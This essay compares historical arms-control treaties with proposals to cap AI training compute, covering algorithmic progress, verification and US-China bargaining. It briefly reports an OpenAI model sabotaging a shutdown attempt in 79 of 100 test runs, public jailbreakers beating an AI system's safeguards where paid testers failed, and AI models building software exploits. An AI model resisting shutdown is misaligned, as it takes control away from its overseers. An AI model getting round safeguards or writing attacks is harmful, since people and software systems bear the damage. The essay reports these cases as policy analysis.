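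A newer criticism is that treaties harm the United States. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, argues that Washington follows even the spirit of its agreements while its rivals ignore them when convenient. The Krasnoyarsk radar and Russia's breaches of the INF Treaty support this argument. Dodge also cites the growth in Soviet warheads after 1972, but the Soviet Union had begun work on the new missiles before SALT I, and the United States also added warheads under the freeze. To blame the treaty, one would have to show that, without it, the Soviet Union would have built less or the United States would have built more to match. Dodge also wrongly states that the ABM Treaty prohibited American research on missile defence.

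Gray thought the ABM Treaty had helped the Soviets by closing off a contest in advanced technology. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* (2009) similarly describes the Soviets as happy to avoid a race they were sure to lose. Maurer, however, thinks the treaty favoured the United States. Both views are reasonable, because the United States had the better technology but Congress was unwilling to pay for it, so each government could see the treaty as protection from a race it might lose.

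Of the superpower agreements of 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty has the best claim to have made both sides safer. Because it strictly limited missile defences, neither side needed extra warheads to get through them. How much it helped depends on how many defences each side would have built without it. Both missile defence programmes were already in difficulty, so the treaty may have prevented less than it seemed to.

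### The naval balance sheet

The naval treaties saved money, but the amount is uncertain. Hall believes that Britain and the United States were about to start a cruiser race in 1929 and that the London treaty prevented it. Both navies then stayed well below their permitted totals in cruisers and smaller ships for several years, so the limits can't have been the main restraint. Hall suggests that the negotiations also reduced spending. Governments saw little point in building up to a limit that the next conference might lower, and the British Treasury used each coming conference as an argument against new ships. Much of the saving would have happened anyway, since neither government expected a major war soon and both wanted to spend less.

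The treaties' largest benefit was probably to relations between Britain and the United States. Britain depended on American trade, credit and industry, and Hall argues that a race would have ended in American superiority and alienated the one power whose friendship Britain could not do without. The treaties let Britain present the loss of its old naval supremacy as equality. The argument assumes that Congress would have paid for a race. According to Maurer and Maurer, President Harding threatened one, telling a journalist privately that if the other powers refused to agree, "the United States is going to go to it". But Senator William Borah was leading strong opposition to naval spending, and the threat may have been partly a bluff.

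The treaties brought less than a decade of calm. In 1927, an attempt to extend the limits to cruisers caused a quarrel between Britain and the United States. Relations recovered, and by the mid-1930s the two navies were working together closely, which Hall thinks helped them as wartime allies.

Hall judges the treaties most harshly for their effect on Japan. The lower ratio offended Japanese opinion, while the ban on new bases made Japan secure by leaving Britain and the United States unable to challenge it in its own waters. The 1930 treaty set off a constitutional crisis that weakened the politicians who favoured cooperation with the West. Hall thinks the treaties sped up Japan's turn against the West but did not start it. A more generous ratio would have made a difference only if those politicians could have survived the Depression and the army's ambitions in China.

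Maurer and Maurer put more of the blame on American weakness in the 1930s, arguing that Japanese leaders stopped fearing American industry because they doubted the United States would use it. This explanation assumes that earlier American shipbuilding would have deterred Japan. It might have, but when the United States began building a huge fleet, Japan attacked before the ships were ready.

The treaties also had gaps in the countries they bound and the technology they covered. Hall describes a chain of rivalries in Europe in which the Soviet navy worried Germany, the German navy worried France, and the French navy worried Britain. Britain had accepted limits with the United States and Japan while several of its neighbours remained free to build. It brought Germany and the Soviet Union into agreements in 1937, but the Soviet Union insisted on exempting its Pacific fleet because Japan would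 not accept limits. Hall writes that a cruiser or submarine launched in 1937 was not radically different from one completed fifteen years earlier. Tight budgets were part of the reason. The most important advances of the period were in aircraft, radar and anti-submarine methods, which the treaties barely covered.

Critics can fairly say that the system only postponed naval rivalry outside the British-American relationship. The value of that delay depends on how governments used it. Hall suggests that Britain's 1935 agreement with Germany may have had one accidental benefit. It gave the British a German fleet size to plan against. Without it, they might have spent money on battleships in 1936–39 that instead went to the air force, which would have proved a serious mistake in 1940. But the pause also left Britain less able to rearm at sea. By the time naval rearmament began, many of its naval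 suppliers had closed or moved to merchant work, and Vickers-Armstrong had a monopoly on supplying naval armaments.

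## What could an AI agreement count, and how long would the count mean anything?

Several proposals to limit advanced AI would cap training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb estimates this count by multiplying the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the tokens of text it trains on (words or parts of words), then by six. Patel and Han (2026) also use this rule in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP. One draft treaty sets its ceiling at that level, and today's largest runs use about 10^26 FLOP, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*.

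### Why compute and not capability?

A larger training run needs proportionally more chips to finish in the same time. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and does useful work 40 per cent of the time, a run of 10^24 FLOP would occupy 1,000 chips for 29 days, and a run of 10^26 would occupy 100,000 chips for just as long. Chips are expensive physical objects, and most of the advanced ones are in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some of them compare advanced chips to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that every nuclear bomb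 needs.

A developer can also calculate a training run's compute before starting it, much as a navy knew a ship's designed tonnage before laying the keel. Capability becomes clear only when someone tests the finished model, so a limit on capability would take effect after a developer had already built what the treaty was meant to prevent.

Most benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, also stop being useful within years or even months because the best models reach the top of the scale (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*). Combining many tests into one index helps, but the people who run an index keep changing what goes into it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in September 2025 (Scher, 2025, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*). In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2,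 from the American company Anthropic, led the same index with 65 (O’Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). On Epoch AI's index the two models are 29 points apart, about two years of progress at the recent pace. The Artificial Analysis index had gone from ten tests to nine and had evidently become much harder. A treaty ceiling of 66 set on that index in 2025 would have allowed the leading model of late 2026.

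Developers already tune models to do well on popular tests, and a capability limit would give them a reason to make models do badly instead. Even a score nobody has manipulated leaves a lot out. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's index.

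### Differences from ships and missiles

Compute is easier to define than capability, but it is an input, whereas the Washington treaty counted finished battleships and SALT I counted the silos that held finished missiles. Negotiators have to count an input for AI partly because a finished model is a computer file. Anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost, whereas the US Air Force had to buy every Minuteman III separately. If a treaty allowed each country ten advanced models, each could run millions of copies of all ten. A single forbidden model, if leaked, could also spread to any number of users.

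AI is also a general-purpose technology, as critics of the nuclear comparison often point out. The powers of 1922 lost only naval strength by scrapping battleships. The chips and methods behind a dangerous model may also serve medicine, office work or scientific research, so a cap has an economic cost that grows as AI becomes more useful. Private companies do most of the development, so a government that signed a cap would have to impose it on firms whose income depends on making better models, whereas the navies of 1922 belonged to the governments that signed.

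The difference that matters most for counting is that AI can improve without new hardware. The Air Force needed a new missile to put three warheads in Hotel-02. An AI developer can get a more capable model by finding a better training method and running it on the same chips, in the same building, for the same length of time.

### How fast capability is rising

Epoch AI's index gives the clearest current picture. Ho and colleagues built it on a simple model in which a score depends on the gap between an AI model's capability, C, and a test's difficulty, D:

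score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α sets how sharply scores rise on a particular benchmark. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50 per cent. The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because many models had scores on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the fit could place all 179 on one scale, including models that had no benchmark in common.

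In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. The best non-reasoning models had improved by only 6 points a year. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the previous record of 169. The September trend would have put the record at about 168 by then, and 174 was at the upper edge of Epoch AI's range.

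This rise reflects both larger training runs and better methods, so it doesn't show what would happen under a cap. Comparing two OpenAI models comes closer. GPT-4.5 scored 138 at its release in February 2025, and GPT-5 scored 150 that August. Yet GPT-5 used less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because OpenAI had concentrated on further training of a smaller model. A treaty that capped training compute just above GPT-4.5's level would have allowed GPT-5 five months later.

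### Three estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers measure this kind of improvement by how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. The standard figure is about 3× a year, meaning that each year a developer needs a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated it in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by fitting a statistical model to the compute, performance and dates of hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. Over the whole period the gain came to about 22,000×. The study covered only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

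The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 1.5× to 64× after an update to the data. The estimate also assumes that every lab had equally good methods at any given time, so it would be wrong if labs with better methods tended to use more compute, or less. Anson Ho, the first author, accepted in a February 2026 survey he wrote for Epoch AI's newsletter that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

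That survey nevertheless concludes that progress has probably been faster than 3×. Ho's best guess is about 10× a year, including the later stages of training, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×. He bases this on several studies that used different methods and all allowed for rapid progress. One simple comparison gives a lower figure of 2× to 5× a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does far better on a test of general knowledge than GPT-3, an earlier model trained with the same amount of compute, and the lower figure spreads that gain over the years between them.

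Scher's 60× is a narrower measure of how quickly the compute others need to reach a capability falls once somebody has reached it. He took models from 2023 to 2025 and set thresholds at every fifth point on the Artificial Analysis index. For each threshold, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The results varied enormously, with compute falling by 2.1× a year at a score of 50 and by almost 30,000× at 45, and some lines ran through only two models. A weighted average gave 57×, which Scher rounds to 60×, and the median was 16×. His best guess, taking other studies into account, was 20×, with an 80 per cent range of 2× to 200×.

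Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the result depended on a couple of models that had used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability. Scher recalculated without them and got an average of 44× and a median of 16×, and Shah withdrew that point. He still thought the method exaggerated progress, because developers tune newer models more heavily to the tests and newer models use more compute on each answer. But he agreed that 3× was too low a figure for catching up.

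### What happens to a cap of 10^24 FLOP

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor f each year, then a run at a fixed cap K is worth

K · f^t

after t years, measured in the compute that the original methods would have needed. As with the missile silos, holding capability still means lowering the cap at the same rate, to K / f^t. The table applies this to a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The last column shows how long a developer at the cap would need to match a run of 10^26 made with the methods of the starting date.

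| Yearly fall in compute needed | Worth of the cap after two years | Cap that holds capability still after two years | Time to match a 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9 times the original | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4.2 years |
| 10× | 100 times | 10^22 | 2 years |
| 60× | 3,600 times | 2.8 × 10^20 | 1.1 years |

Even the lowest growth rate in the table is 200 per cent a year, compared with about 14 per cent for warheads per Minuteman silo. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because 100 times the compute doesn't make a model 100 times as capable. Capability tends to rise by roughly equal steps each time compute multiplies by ten. At 10× a year, a developer under a fixed cap would gain one such step every year.

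The bottom row also needs careful reading, because catching up is easier than going first. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capability with 3 per cent of its training compute. The usual count for the smaller model leaves out the compute that went into the larger one, much as standard displacement left out a ship's fuel.

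Under a treaty, the fastest rate would apply mainly to the gap between the cap and the best models that already existed. If governments let models trained with 10^26 FLOP stay in use, developers could learn from them and might reproduce much of their ability in models under a 10^24 FLOP cap within a year or two. After that there would be no larger models to copy, and progress would depend on new methods and new data. Negotiators would therefore have to decide what happens to existing models as well as how large new ones may be. The 1922 negotiators settled the same question by listing ships to scrap, but nobody can be sure that every copy of a model has been deleted.

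### Would a cap slow algorithmic progress too?

The table assumes that methods would improve as quickly under a cap as without one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. It examines which inventions produced the 22,000× gain and whether they helped small and large training runs equally.

Researchers first took a small modern language model and reversed its improvements one at a time. Most were worth less than 2× each. The improvements also overlapped, so together they delivered only 7.9×, rather than the 21.7× predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

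Next they compared two designs at a range of sizes. The LSTM, the leading design before 2017, reads text one token after another. The Transformer, which replaced it and underlies today's language models, can draw on every earlier part of a passage at once. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, which makes it a scale-dependent improvement.

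The researchers then extended these trends to the computing budgets of 2023. At that scale, the change from the LSTM to an early Transformer was worth 352×. Dividing compute better between larger models and more training text, a change whose benefit also depends on scale, was worth another 3.7×. Smaller improvements brought the total since 2012 to about 3,360×. The two large changes account for 88 per cent of that total on a logarithmic scale, the usual way to divide gains that multiply.

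The computing budgets of notable models grew about fourfold a year, and each increase made the same two changes more useful. Earlier studies of the historical rate may have mistaken that growing benefit for a steady supply of new inventions. Someone who had stayed at 10^16 FLOP for a decade might have seen a total gain of only 20×, or about 1.35× a year. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, might substantially slow algorithmic progress. A cap might also make new methods harder to discover, since an idea that helps only in large runs can look worthless in a small one.

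The measured rate of improvement also depends on the starting point. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the model works on each token. A series of ever larger models of this kind appears to gain 63 per cent a year in efficiency when compared with an LSTM, an older design, but only a constant 2× when compared with an ordinary Transformer. Negotiators setting a cap need the rate of improvement over current methods at the size they intend to allow, rather than a long historical average.

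Patel and Han came closer to measuring it by training small models, using up to 10^19 FLOP, with the published methods and public text collections of different years from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data was worth a 12× increase in compute and better model design a 3.7× increase. Together they were worth 1.57× a year. At that rate, a developer training at a cap of 10^24 FLOP could, after two years, match a run about 2.5 times that size that used the methods and data available when the cap was set. Matching such a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about ten years.

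Forethought argues that if most gains depend on scale, a hard cap on training runs would work better than earlier estimates suggested, and governments would have less need to restrict research as well. Restricting new methods while letting training runs grow would work worse, because larger runs make good methods easier to notice.

### Why the slow estimates may not apply

The evidence for scale dependence comes from very small experiments. The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues used to compare designs had 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated the results to runs of about 10^22 FLOP. Ho calls this kind of extrapolation heroic. A modest error in the slope makes a large difference when extended that far. Better tuning of the LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap between the designs.

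Their study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. Ho notes that capabilities rose over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than a few inventions whose benefits depend on scale. Data can improve under a cap on training compute, since filtering text or commissioning new practice problems doesn't require a larger training run.

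Patel and Han left out two of the newer sources of progress. One is synthetic data, text that AI models write for other models to learn from. The other is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. They say that many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning. Their 1.57× is therefore probably too low for a developer using every current technique. But careful selection of data may help large models less than small ones, because a large model has room to learn from poor text as well as good.

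How well reinforcement learning works may depend on the model's scale. Forethought points out that a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes, and that small models seem to level off sooner, but nobody has published a clean measurement of the effect. The 10^24 cap also differs from the limit in a historical comparison because labs have already trained models at a hundred times the cap, and developers would start with what they had learned from those runs.

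### Running a model for longer

A cap on training compute doesn't cover the compute a model uses after training. Reasoning models can work through a problem in thousands of words before they answer, and developers can have a model try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. In Ho's survey, the step to early reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have.

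Longer reasoning takes time and money. O'Shei reports that when Claude Fable 5.2 ran the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index, each task took an average of 45 minutes and cost an average of $26.54. The model generated 275 million tokens in all, almost four times the median for competing systems. The gains usually shrink as the reasoning gets longer, so each further improvement costs several times as much as the last.

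Scher thinks the cost of running a model matters little for the worst risks, because an attacker would pay it. He cites a study in which AI models found ways to break into software for about $24 per success. In more recent tests that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Shah replies that cost does matter for most useful work, since the models have to compete with people and cheaper software. Both can be right, because $1,000 per answer may be too expensive for a company's routine work but trivial for a government attacking a rival's network.

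A treaty that capped training models but not running them would give developers a strong reason to shift money from larger training runs to longer answers. They would have the hardware, because the new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown by about 2.5× a year since 2024. Newer chips' performance at running models can also improve more than their rated operations per second, so even a count of operations might miss part of the gain.

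### Measurements that would settle the rate

The most useful experiment would repeat Patel and Han's comparison near the proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP, because their largest runs used only a hundred-thousandth of that. Researchers could train models with the methods and data of successive years, using 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP for each and counting the compute used for reinforcement learning. If the yearly efficiency gain stayed near 1.5×, a fixed cap could keep developers well behind today's largest runs for about a decade. If the gain were near 10×, governments would have to cut the cap tenfold every year to get the same effect.

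A second version of the experiment would bar the newer models from learning from any model above the cap. The difference between the two results would show how much of Scher's 60× comes from copying larger models, and so how much a treaty would gain by withdrawing those models.

Negotiators would also need to know how much longer a small model must run to match one trained with ten times the compute, and on which tasks no amount of extra running time is enough. Without this information, they can't tell how much capability a training cap allows. Companies hold most of the relevant data. Ho found too little public information about compute in the later stages of training to estimate even a basic trend.

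## How might an AI agreement keep up with progress, and would rivals accept it?

A fixed cap on training compute allows more capable models every year, because training methods keep improving. Negotiators could keep lowering the cap, restrict research on training methods, or give up on a cap and ask only that each side give warning of its largest projects. They would also have to persuade both the United States, which leads in AI, and China, which is some months behind, to accept the agreement.

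### Capping compute and restricting research

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted the treaty with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. They want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to make it safe. Their rules depend on the size of a training run:

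- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.

The coalition, led by the United States and China, could change these thresholds after the treaty took effect. It could do so quickly because only a few governments would have to consent.

A second rule limits hardware outside monitored sites, where nobody could keep together more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them need about 18 days for a run of 10^22 FLOP and about five years for one of 10^24. A group of chips small enough to go unmonitored would therefore take years to complete a run that the first rule forbids.

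The treaty's compute thresholds become too loose as training methods improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess. After two years, 16 chips could train a model in 18 days that is as good as the best the treaty's ceiling allowed at the start. The coalition could lower its thresholds, but it would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

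They would therefore also prohibit research that makes general AI models more capable or makes the treaty harder to verify. By their estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work. Inspectors would confirm that developers used only approved methods in the monitored runs. Work on narrow applications, such as self-driving cars, could continue.

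With the list of approved methods, negotiators don't have to define what counts as a new method, much as the Washington treaty's list of named ships meant they didn't have to define a new type. But an inspector checking for unapproved methods would have to examine a company's training code, which is among its most valuable secrets, whereas anyone could recognise a battleship.

The restrictions would also harm science. A better way to train a model of proteins may work just as well on a general model, so someone would have to decide which medical research to allow. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They hope the damage outside AI would be negligible, but don't show this. They defend the restrictions mainly by arguing that a cap on compute alone would fail, perhaps suddenly. By one estimate they cite, the Transformer was worth about two years of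 ordinary progress in a single step. The research ban could be narrower if a compute cap slowed progress by itself, as Gundlach and colleagues think it might.

The objection about liberty is harder to answer. Governments would know where every large group of AI chips was and would keep track of individual scientists. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but reply that the present course is more dangerous because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They add that the United States already inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of nuclear research. The reply is persuasive only to people who already think superintelligence is likely soon, since anyone else would be accepting definite intrusion to guard against a danger they doubt.

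### When to relax the limits, and how to leave

Scher and colleagues would keep the limits for decades if necessary, but describe only in general terms what would justify lifting them. Finke (2026) tries to be more specific in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. None of the earlier treaties Finke surveys defines success. They mostly deal with members that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

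The conditions that are easiest to check tend to be the least informative about risk. A fixed expiry date is unambiguous, but AI may be no safer by then. A period without serious AI accidents is weak evidence about later, more capable models, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose. Safety tests measure risk more directly but can mislead. In one case Finke describes, paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

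Finke therefore suggests postponing the decision. The limits would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for raising the cap. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. A member could also leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far, which took about four months. This would give members time to respond if an outsider began building one. The Washington treaty's two years' notice suited battleships, which took about three years to build.

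The plan's weakness is its assumption that members will mainly want to raise the cap. Finke accepts that AI would keep improving under the cap, but the improvement over five years could be very large. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by 3× a year, a training run at the original cap would, by the first review, match one 243 times larger at the start. At 10× a year the multiple would be 100,000, and even at Patel and Han's 1.57× it would be almost ten. The organisation would need the power to lower the cap long before the five years were up.

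A government that wanted the treaty to end could also refuse to agree on new conditions. Finke replies that states are more likely to sign and obey a treaty they can leave, and that a chosen subset of members could make the decision instead. Finke cites the Washington naval treaty as a precedent but says it lasted 24 years, when it lasted less than 15.

### Warning without a cap

A more modest agreement would let both countries keep improving their models but require them to declare their largest training runs in advance. Daley (2026) examines such an agreement between the United States and China in *Proving the Negative*. Undeclared runs above a set amount of compute would be illegal. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that are hard to alter unnoticed. A joint technical body would compare these records with lists of chips and could ask for access if something looked wrong.

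The London treaty of 1936 required a similar exchange of plans four months before a navy laid a keel, although it also limited the ships. Without a cap, the two governments don't need to agree on how much capability is too much. Better methods would still make the threshold out of date, because a smaller, undeclared run could produce an important model. But the other country would only miss a warning, whereas under a cap it might have given up its own large runs for nothing.

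Much of Daley's article is about why verification might get harder as monitoring improves. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from seismologists. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

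Daley expects a similar argument over AI. Records that show whether a training run was legal may also show how quickly a country can assemble computing power, or which data centres do military work. AI tools would help inspectors find violations, but also help them learn things the treaty did not entitle them to know. The country under inspection would then release less data, which would leave more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the inspecting country could use that doubt to demand more access.

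This could happen, but SALT I's satellites and the INF Treaty's inspections showed that it isn't inevitable. Better monitoring helps when it answers one question and reveals little else. Daley wants AI monitoring to meet this standard and to let the inspected country see exactly what data went to the other side. He admits that nobody knows whether such a system would work against a determined government. He also proposes that both countries test the equipment together before their negotiating positions harden.

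The agreement would give warning only if the other country detected a secret training run before it finished. Once a developer has trained and copied a model, the other country finds out too late. A warning agreement also does nothing to slow a country whose own models are becoming dangerous. Daley presents it as a weaker bargain than a cap, one that rivals might accept while the race continues.

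### Bargaining over speed

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international tools for "pacing the frontier". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a specified capability level are developed. This definition depends on measuring capability, which is much harder than counting compute. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) objects that nobody has worked out what pacing would mean in practice.

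Any negotiated pace also has to account for the American lead. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that restrains both countries. Such a threat makes refusing a deal less attractive. Japan had a similar reason to accept a smaller fleet in 1921, because its navy minister thought Japan could not outbuild the United States.

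China could retaliate, however. It has already prepared export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony. In November 2026 it extended a pause on them while it waited to see how Washington would enforce new chip rules, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). A threat also needs a believable promise to stop if the other side complies. If that promise meant selling China more advanced chips, it would meet strong opposition in Washington. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the United States should reject any deal that exchanges chips for Chinese safety commitments. Governments can also become reluctant to give up what they meant to trade away, as the United States did with the long-range cruise missile.

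If the two countries did agree to pause, they would have to keep trusting the arrangement as conditions changed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show why this could get harder. In the model, if the leader stops when the follower is six months behind, the follower needs twelve months to catch up, because it had been getting about 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months, so a country that secretly resumed development would advance faster the longer the pause had lasted. After a two-year pause, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months.

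The leader has to discover a violation and respond before the follower catches up. The faster the follower can catch up, the more monitoring is needed to deter a violation. In Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth once the follower can catch up in less than 6.9 months.

| Assumption | How long the pause can last |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
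| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |

*Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *How to pace the US frontier*, would have the two countries pause for five years from 2035, much longer than any figure in the table. Gan's numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out the danger that monitoring will reveal secrets, which would probably shorten the pause. The model also takes the growth of computing power as given. A pause that limits training but not chips diverts competition into chips, so limiting new chips would lengthen the pause in Gan's model. Scher and colleagues would track new chips but let existing ones keep running. They acknowledge that a country could then resume development quickly, whereas rebuilding a dismantled chip industry might take a decade.

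### Is there a deadline?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. Barnett, who also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. Some obstacles could go away, for example if states that refuse inspections change their minds or AI companies lose political influence. Chips would be difficult to find once they had spread to many countries. Barnett considers it almost impossible to reverse progress in training methods or to undo the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

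Training a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The files for the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a single disk. Even a government that deleted every copy of a dangerous model could not prove it had done so, so inspectors would have to watch every group of chips large enough to run the model.

A MIRV ban had a similar deadline, because it had to come before either country finished its flight tests. Like flight testing, a large training run is the most visible stage of development, and its effects are hard to reverse. A country that has finished has a reason to offer a ban that stops only its rival, which is roughly what the United States did in April 1970.

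AI is in some ways harder to limit than MIRVs were. An air force with a tested MIRV still had to build and install each missile, and inspectors could later check that it had removed the extra warheads. Nobody has found a comparable check for an AI model stored as a computer file. American officials also knew roughly how many test flights a new missile needed, whereas nobody knows in advance which training run will produce a dangerous model. Barnett concludes that governments should act early.

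But missing the deadline for one AI model would not be as final. A treaty could still prevent the next, more capable one, at least until existing models could do most of the research needed to create it. The opportunity to act shrinks in stages, and people will disagree about which stage matters. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could do great harm directly or greatly help to develop one that could. By that standard, some may think the critical stage has already passed. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

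Uncertainty about the deadline doesn't justify every restriction, but Barnett's immediate proposals are less burdensome than a pause. Governments would record where AI chips are, stop chip production from spreading to too many places, develop monitoring equipment and require companies to report dangerous capabilities. The main gap is the monitoring equipment, which has not got far beyond prototypes. These measures would be useful even to a government that never joined a treaty, much as satellites were useful with or without SALT.

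### What the leader would give up

The choice for the leading country depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks the race is. Suppose it cares only about its eventual share of the power and wealth that AI brings, and counts a catastrophe as zero. It should accept an agreement if

(1 − p_a) · s ≥ (1 − p_r) · w

Here p_a and p_r are the chances of catastrophe with an agreement and in a race, and s and w are the shares the leader expects in each case. If an agreement cuts the risk from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the leader should insist on keeping about 92 per cent of what it would get by racing. If the risk falls from 75 per cent to 40 per cent, figures that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, 42 per cent is enough. A government that expected a lasting monopoly from racing would therefore accept equality with its rival only in the second case. One that considered extinction far worse than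 losing the race would accept a smaller share in both cases.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) think the United States should try to keep its lead in AI. They expect China to sign an agreement and break it, while courts make American companies comply. They also think China wants limits because it is behind. They consider meaningful inspection almost impossible because the same model can write a legal brief or plan a fraud. Instead of an agreement, they would deny China advanced chips, the machines that make them and access to American computing services.

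The risk of cheating is serious, and Dodge and Hochberg's point about inspection is a good objection to any treaty that tries to control how people use AI. It is a weaker objection to a limit on training, which inspectors could monitor through chips and data centres. Their own policy also depends on knowing where chips go, and they complain that the United States enforces its existing controls poorly. Their article also cites tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged an attempt to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs when it was not explicitly told to allow shutdown. A lead over China would not make such a model safer. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that an AI model largely wrote that part of the article.

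They believe China would welcome limits because it is behind, while Goldstein and Salib believe China would refuse them for the same reason. Both could be right about different agreements. As with Russia's field guns in 1899, it matters whether the country that is behind is allowed to catch up first. China would probably sign only an agreement that let it narrow the gap, which would make the agreement hard for Washington to accept.

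The United States might also benefit from slowing down alone. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal. In Gan's model, this effect makes the American lead last twelve months after a halt instead of six. Gan set the size of the effect to match an estimate by the AI Futures Project, so the two arguments are not independent.

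A government that signed would still have to restrain its own companies. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development, but each company would fall behind if it slowed alone. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic signed deals for up to $517 billion of computing in the eleven months to August 2026. Investors who have paid for that growth would lose money under a strict cap.

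### Talks and bills in late 2026

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, saying that the United States had to stay ahead of China. Hsiao (2026) adds in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that the executive who had proposed one conceded that a limit both countries could verify might not be achievable. Later that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The channel could carry the warnings Daley has in mind, but it does not require either country to declare a training run.

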